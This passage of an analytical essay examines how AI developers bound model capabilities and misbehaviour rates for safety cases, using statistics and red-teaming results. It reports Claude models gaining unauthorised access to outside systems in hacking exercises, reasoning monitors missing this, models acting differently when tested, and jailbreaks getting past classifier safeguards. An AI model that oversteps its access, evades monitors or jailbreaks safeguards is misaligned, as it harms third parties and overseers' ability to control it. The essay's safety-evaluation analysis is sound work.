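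Anthropic used a similar argument for Mythos Preview. It placed the model below the threshold mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic did so even though the model's gains were above the previous trend, which it attributed to causes other than AI speeding up its research. The cause matters for judging whether AI is already automating research, but an above-trend gain weakens a bound based on the trend whatever caused it.

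Outside reviewers now rely on the same kind of information. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model's AI research capabilities to be well below those of its own researchers and engineers, and noted that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR had assessed Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. But METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. Two assessments that share most of their evidence are likely to agree, so their agreement adds less confidence than an independent test would.

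METR's conclusions have also become more hesitant. In June 2026 it believed that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, and said it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. This wording fits the evidence, but it gives no numerical probability, so a safety case that needs the chance of full automation to be below 1% could not use it.

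More access has not removed the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

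Mowshowitz more bluntly calls these decisions "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a somewhat stronger model has crossed a threshold. He accepts that most of the decisions are good but disputes the one on automated research for Mythos 5.2.

His complaint applies even where he agrees with the result. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked with the model on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this is below the threshold for help with novel weapons, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Expert judgement can support an upper bound much better if the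 developer commits to that number in advance, because the developer is then less free to accept each small increase.

### Acting as if the capability were present

A developer that cannot establish an upper bound that rules out a dangerous capability can follow a precautionary rule and apply the safeguards that the capability would require. In the terms used earlier, if the developer cannot show that S + g < D, it proceeds as if the model had reached D.

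Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. These include stronger controls against theft of the weights and classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them, as it had for every earlier model. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold.

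OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that area.

A "cannot rule out" decision changes which claim the safety case needs. The developer stops arguing that the model is too weak to do harm and argues instead that the safeguards would stop a model strong enough to do it. The decision is neither a lower nor an upper bound on capability, though people can easily misread its announcement as a finding that the model is dangerous.

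The rule makes sense for the same reason as acting on a doubtful test success: an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one. But this reasoning works only while there are adequate safeguards to apply. If nobody has adequate safeguards for a capability level, acting as if the capability were present means withholding the model, which gives the company a much stronger motive to conclude that it can rule the capability out.

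Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It places the model below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than before. Anthropic also placed Fable 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Under a strict precautionary rule, Anthropic would have assumed that both models had reached CB-2 because it was uncertain. It acted on its best estimate instead, which may be reasonable if the estimate is good, but gives up much of the rule's protection if the estimate is wrong.

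The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define tiers of risk, at least partly in terms of model capabilities, and to use those tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty in the sources of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment; in the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments; and in the safeguards, which someone may get around.

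Past accuracy is the most useful item for a bound based on trends, because the developer can use it to calculate a safety margin. If earlier projections have fallen short of the measured result by up to a factor of 1.5, a developer with a danger level of 30 hours should act once its projection reaches 20. However, there are few past projections to learn from. METR had been making them for only about eight months when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Code also doesn't set a size for the margin, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions from the same projection.

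## What can a run of clean tests say about how often a model misbehaves?

To argue that a model could do serious harm but almost never will, a developer needs an upper bound on propensity. Propensity is easier to bound than capability in one respect, because a random sample of situations provides evidence about untested ones. The usual evidence is a clean run, in which testers try the model in many cases and see no misbehaviour.

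### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in an unknown share p of cases, and testers try n cases chosen at random. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If p were high, a clean run would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run is exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

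p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need about three million clean tests. More generally, to show that a deployment will produce no more than one failure on average, they need about three times as many clean tests as the deployment will have uses.

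The 95% means that the method would give a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. The 0.1% is an upper limit on the rate rather than an estimate of it, since a model that never misbehaves would get the same bound.

Kaur calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of passing it. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, so even a clean run on it gives a bound of 0.14%.

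A clean run is even weaker evidence that a developer has halved a rate that was already low. By Kaur's method, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14. But they multiply the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only 1.3, because a clean run would be unsurprising at either rate. Multiplying those odds by ten would take about 4,600 clean prompts.

### When some tests fail

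If the model fails k of the n tests, the same reasoning gives an exact bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. With k = 0, this is the equation for a clean run. For other values, a computer can find p by trial and error.

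| Failures | Upper bound after 3,000 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

One failure therefore doesn't invalidate a claim about a rate, though it raises the upper bound by more than half. For harms so severe that a single case is unacceptable, the developer needs to understand the failure, even if the bound on its frequency is low.

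The method also assumes that testers report every run. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and a developer who sees a failure throws out the results and starts another 3,000 tests. Each run has a 5% chance of being clean, so after 14 runs the developer is more likely than not to have a clean one to publish.

### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound holds if the tests are independent, the test cases come from the same distribution as cases in deployment, the system stays the same, and somebody notices every failure. In practice, most violations of these conditions raise the true bound above 3/n.

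Tests are often not independent, because people write many prompts from one template. If 3,000 prompts are really 300 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten alike, the testers effectively have only 300 tests and the bound is 1%. Usually the results within a group are only partly alike, and Kaur then divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts to a group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 prompts count as about 1,580 independent tests and the bound rises to 0.19%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for a formal bound. Salako and Zhao (2022) build such a model in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, where the chance of a failure can depend on whether the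 previous test failed.

Kaur's example from a safety report shows how easily the unit of counting can change from prompts to responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, so the interval covers the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users receive individual responses, and the published numbers aren't enough to calculate how often those are worse than the refusal.

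The second condition is about where the test cases come from. If no kind of case is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times the rate in the test. A developer who can defend a value of w can therefore still state a bound. But no value of w is large enough if the test leaves out a kind of case that occurs in deployment. Suppose 2% of real uses are long sessions with tools and the test contains only short chats. The model might fail in all of those sessions, so 3,000 clean chats support only the claim that the overall failure rate is below about 2.1%.

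Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. On a measure of similarity in wording and meaning, prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Those requests came from ordinary users, and the test sets may be more like what attackers send. Even so, attackers break the condition because they choose inputs that make the model fail. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks it.

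The third condition fails whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, even to fix a failure that the tests had found. If testers run 1,500 clean tests before an update and 1,500 after it, only the second 1,500 apply directly to the current version, so the bound is 0.2%.

### Failures that nobody notices

Somebody also has to decide whether each response was a failure. With thousands of tests this is usually an automated grader, often another AI model. If the grader catches a share s of failures, testers will see failures at a rate of s × p, and the clean run limits only that product. The bound on p is therefore

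3/(n × s).

A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the bound, so 3,000 apparently clean tests allow a rate of 0.2%.

Testers rarely know s exactly, and because it measures protection, they need a lower bound on it. They can get one by giving the grader known failures. If it catches 50 out of 100, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 41% of failures, so the bound on the model's failure rate is multiplied by 2.4 instead of 2. Each of the two bounds can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so the combined result can be wrong up to 10% of the time.

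Known failures are a good test of a grader only if they resemble the unknown ones. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. As part of the investigation, it tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the whole environment as simulated and so find no real harm. A grader with this weakness might catch every known failure and still miss most failures of this kind.

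Anthropic's search for the incidents also shows that failures can be missed before any grader sees them. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which the prompt had told the model it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search to quickly scan roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

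A confidence bound calculated from the 141,000 transcripts could not have allowed for this, because the missing set had no chance of being in the sample.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to show that the search rarely misses one. Because it caught all four, Anthropic could be 95% confident only that it catches at least 47% of such incidents (0.47^4 is about 0.05). Even this assumes that the unknown incidents resemble the known ones.

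Dividing the incidents by 481 million would also be misleading. They involved seven test runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. But when Anthropic recreated such an exercise, with a setup error and no solution within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved roughly 30% of the time. The rate across all transcripts is so much lower because most of them gave the model no comparable opportunity. A developer therefore has to state the range of situations that a rate covers. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so no number of clean results from its earlier tests could have bounded how often a model would misbehave in one.

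### Why engineers gave up on testing for very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take three times as long, with no failures.

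Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they fix each bug, then project the trend instead of waiting for a long clean run. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. The trend also may not continue. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point to evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off because each new fix becomes as likely to do damage as to help.

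They also give a formula for the chance that a system with a clean record will stay clean. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe the assessor's beliefs before the test. If a is 1 and b is very small, which represents a vague prior belief, this is simply t₀/(t₀ + t). The same formula works approximately for counts of conversations. After 3,000 clean conversations, the chance of another 3,000 without a failure is only 50%, and the chance of a million is 0.3%.

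Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics won't remove. One alternative they discuss is to design the wider system so that its safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

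AI models are easier to test than flight software in some ways. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second for years, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, and a large company can run three million test conversations. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they add that as tests get longer, it matters more whether the testing software is trustworthy, and whether the "oracle", which decides if each answer is correct, is too. For an AI model the oracle is the grader, and running more tests doesn't make it more trustworthy.

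The scale of deployment also offsets much of the advantage. People query language models billions of times a day, so even a failure rate of one in a million means thousands of failures daily.

### Starting from what the assessor already knows

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have experience with earlier versions or good reasons to trust the design. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate), which few people could justify.

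In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as being "90% confident" that a probability of failure is below 0.001, an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018). The method then considers every prior distribution that fits that belief and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

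In a simple case one can work this out by hand. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 0.1%. The most pessimistic prior that fits puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.01%, and the other 10% just above 0.1%, where a clean run is as likely as it can be for a model that misses the target. After n clean tests, the developer's confidence in the target is then

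0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

This reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. But if the developer had started with only 50% confidence, the method would require about 3,270 tests, more than the rule of three. (The two kinds of 95% don't mean quite the same thing, since here it is a degree of belief about this model.)

This partly addresses the problem of very low rates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make it feasible to test self-driving cars if confidence in them is already fairly high. In the example, it cuts the number of tests by a factor of 3.6, which is useful but far from the factor of thousands that Butler and Finelli's aircraft would need. The reduction also depends entirely on the initial 90%. An engineer might get that figure from years of experience with similar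 control systems. It is much harder to justify for a new AI model, whose predecessors may have behaved differently for reasons nobody understands.

The approach can support stronger claims when there is a real chance that a system has no faults. If an assessor is justifiably 90% confident that a component cannot fail, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail, however long people use it. An assessor might justifiably have that confidence in a simple permission check, but almost certainly not in a language model that chooses its words partly at random.

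*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two further developments. In the first, a company releases a system in stages, starting small to limit harm while evidence is scarce. Safe operation at each stage then tightens the bound for the next. In the second, assessors apply evidence from an old version to a new one, assuming the change was an improvement. Staged release suits AI models well, at least for failures that are tolerable in small numbers. Reusing evidence after an update is riskier, because retraining can make a model better on average but worse in some situations.

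### Estimating rates too low to observe

A clean run shows only that each response was acceptable, not how close the model came to giving a bad one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

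*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Most prompts in a large deployment have a negligible elicitation probability, so much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest values. The method measures this probability for each test prompt, takes the ten highest values and extends their trend to a larger number of prompts. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

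Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, its size will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. Those exponents correspond to probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60, both far higher than that of any prompt in the original test.

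Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten with the highest probabilities, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for key words, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

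These are good forecasts for such a difficult problem, but they are not upper bounds. A 95% bound should be too low no more than 5% of the time, and these forecasts were too low about a third of the time. A developer can't fix this by multiplying each forecast by ten, because 28% of them were off by more than a factor of ten and some of those may have been underestimates. The forecasts come with no measure of uncertainty, and they can change considerably with the choice of test prompts because they depend on only ten of them. They also assume that deployment draws its prompts from the same source as the test. The largest deployments Jones and colleagues simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of prompts would extend the trend well beyond the range they checked.

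Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which takes less. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers much more common. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe version. Its weight is then 0.001. In 500 samples it will appear about 50 times, and 50 × 0.001/500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers.

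On the models Angell and colleagues tested, the method generally matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the grader makes carry over into its results. The tests used single questions to small models that don't reason before they answer, so the method's accuracy for large models working as agents is unknown.

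Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of its prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one request, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer five times in a trillion. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, the estimate was 0.15%, about 300 million times higher.

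The estimate of five in a trillion is hard to check. If the original model occasionally writes some kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely writes, most sets of samples from the unsafe version will contain none, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem. A developer could look for such answers by sampling the original model directly, but the rule of three applies again. After 10,000 samples without a harmful answer, the upper bound for that one prompt would be 0.03%, or 60 million times the estimate.

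## What does a failed attack show about a safeguard?

A test with no failures on sampled prompts puts an upper bound on the average failure rate, but attackers look for the inputs that work best. Developers try to find those inputs first through red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system or its safeguards fail. Security researchers call an input that gets past a model's safeguards a jailbreak.

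A safeguard might fail on one prompt in ten million. Testers who try three million random prompts will probably see no failures, and the zero-failure bound will then correctly put the failure rate below one in a million. But an attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it repeatedly, and the safeguard will fail nearly every time.

A test in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows the same difference. The safeguard uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to check what users send and what the main model writes. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers cut the prompts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This is a large improvement in the average, but about 440 prompts still worked, and an attacker may need only one.

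A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, just as one success at a task proves a capability. An unsuccessful search bounds only what attackers could find with that much effort, skill and access.

### Two trials of the same kind of safeguard

The research paper behind the announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. The reasoning is that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong, so an attack that works only occasionally is of limited use.

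Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. They tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000". Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, the best result was six out of ten.

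If the 183 people were a random sample of attackers, Anthropic could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.6% of such attackers would succeed with similar effort.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline universal one.

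The challenge used different questions and rules from the first trial, but the two results are compatible. Four of the 339 participants succeeded, which is 1.2% and within the 1.6% bound. That bound still left room for the safeguard to break, since 1.6% of 339 is about five people. A low upper bound on the share of attackers who succeed gives little protection if one success is enough, especially when the person who finds the jailbreak can publish it.

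Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would have more than a week.

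### Effort as a measure

Many testers now report how long a safeguard took to break, because skilled testers so often succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards required a new attack and took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

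The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies widely by topic. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute says that his team took about 5 hours to break one model on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute also found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it is protected (R² = 0.097), so a developer can't assume that a more capable model is better protected. The institute attributes the differences in protection mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

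Time to break is a useful measure for comparing systems, but it's easy to misread as a bound. Write A for the set of possible attackers and t(a) for the time that attacker a needs. The effort that protects the system is

B = min over a in A of t(a).

Because B is a minimum, every successful attack puts an upper bound on it. The 7-hour result shows that B is at most about 7 hours, provided attackers include people as skilled as the institute's testers. But a safety case needs a lower bound on B, and for that the developer has to assume that no attacker will be faster than the testers were. Inability arguments rely on the same assumption about testers and attackers. The assumption is easier to defend if the claim covers only novices, whom the institute expects to take far longer.

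A developer can restate the claim so that the evidence supports it. "Nobody can break this safeguard" might become "ten experienced testers with ordinary customer access spent 40 hours each, and none of them found a universal jailbreak". This only records what happened. To draw conclusions about future attackers, the developer has to treat the testers as a sample of them. With ten unsuccessful testers, up to 26% of similar people might still succeed in 40 hours, at 95% confidence. With 100, the limit falls to 3%. One tester who works for 400 hours puts in as much time as the ten did, but the result provides almost no evidence about what somebody with different skills would find.

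*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of attackers matters. Paid participants made 569,000 attempts on one version of the newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the paid programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Total red-teaming hours can also overstate how long one attacker would need. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final version. The red-teamers found one high-risk weakness, an attack that got at least half the detail an unguarded model gives on more than five of eight questions. The person who found it needed 30 hours. A safety case about lone skilled attackers should use the 30-hour figure, because the total covers the whole group's search.

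Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare their systems by the number of high-risk weaknesses per thousand attempts. The last column adds a 95% upper bound on each rate, calculated as if the attempts were independent.

| Version of the classifiers | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
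| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The final version has the lowest measured rate but not the lowest upper bound, because it had the fewest attempts. If it were as easy to break as the previous generation, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The new design is probably stronger, but the counts alone are modest evidence of that.

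Logged hours are also weak evidence about attack methods invented after the testing. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier manual testing could not have covered it, however long it lasted. Automation also makes human hours a poorer measure of effort, since an attacker with the right software may need more computing and less time. A claim about effort therefore needs to state when the testing took place and which tools the testers had.

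### What counts as a break

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first trial set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Whether he is right depends on the attacker. A novice who needs help with every step may not succeed with a partial jailbreak, but a trained chemist who is stuck on one step may need only one answer. A bound on universal jailbreaks therefore covers the risk from novices better than the risk from trained chemists.

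An attacker who gets past the safeguards may end up with a much weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

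Anthropic now grades jailbreaks on four scales: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the attack works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This doesn't rule out a critical jailbreak that the search missed. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is serious on all four scales, so one that works on every task but is hard to discover could also exist without contradicting the statement. Anthropic adds that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

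The searches behind the statement were fairly small. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to attack software with known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test this directly. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker and got useful information on two of 200 questions. Anthropic's own automated attacker could make at most 400 calls to the model, so its failures are weak evidence about an attacker who makes 4,000.

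People can also disagree about whether a break happened. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and rejected it. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own safeguard.

### Estimating what a search has missed

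Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest, because they want to know how many species they haven't seen. A standard tool is the Good–Turing estimator. If n observations include f₁ species that turned up exactly once, the chance that the next observation is a new species is about

f₁/n.

To see why, we can imagine that each observation in turn had come last. It would have revealed a new species only if no other observation was of that species, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n observations.

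In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies this to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for faults. He treats each path an input can take through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on software that reads images and tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. In that time, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447/63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

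An input that causes a crash for the first time also counts as a new species, so the chance of finding a crash can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) likewise describes the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound when no error has appeared. The estimate is cautious, because if the inputs were a random sample, the zero-failure method would give a tighter bound of about 5 in 100 million after the first 12 hours. But Good–Turing also shows whether a search is still finding new behaviour, which a count of zero crashes can't show.

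Red-teamers could use the same arithmetic. They found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, so the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new one is 1 in 198,000. Another 198,000 attempts should find about one more. If they had found no weaknesses, the estimate would be zero, which isn't useful. Böhme avoids this problem by counting paths as well as crashes. Testers of a safeguard could also count the kinds of partial break they find, which is another reason to record the results Willison wanted to see. If they keep finding new kinds, each only once, there are probably more to find.

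The estimate assumes that every observation comes from the same source, but neither fuzzers nor attackers search that way. A fuzzer generates new inputs from earlier ones that gave interesting results. In Böhme's example, it had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and a related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to adaptive search. In his tests on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

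Human attackers adapt much more than fuzzers. A tester who finds one weakness will probably try variations on it, so the log fills with repeats and f₁/n falls, even though nobody has looked anywhere else. Then a new idea makes a group of attacks possible. In the public challenge, there were no complete successes in the first five days, and a forecast based on that record would have missed the four that came in the next two days. Participants had spent the week learning from the grader, and Anthropic had added cash prizes on the third day.

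Böhme also stresses that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. For a red team, the equivalent is the set of attacks its members could think of and carry out. A Good–Turing estimate is therefore at best a prediction of what the same people would find if they continued, and a different attacker may find something else.

### Where the safeguard is switched off

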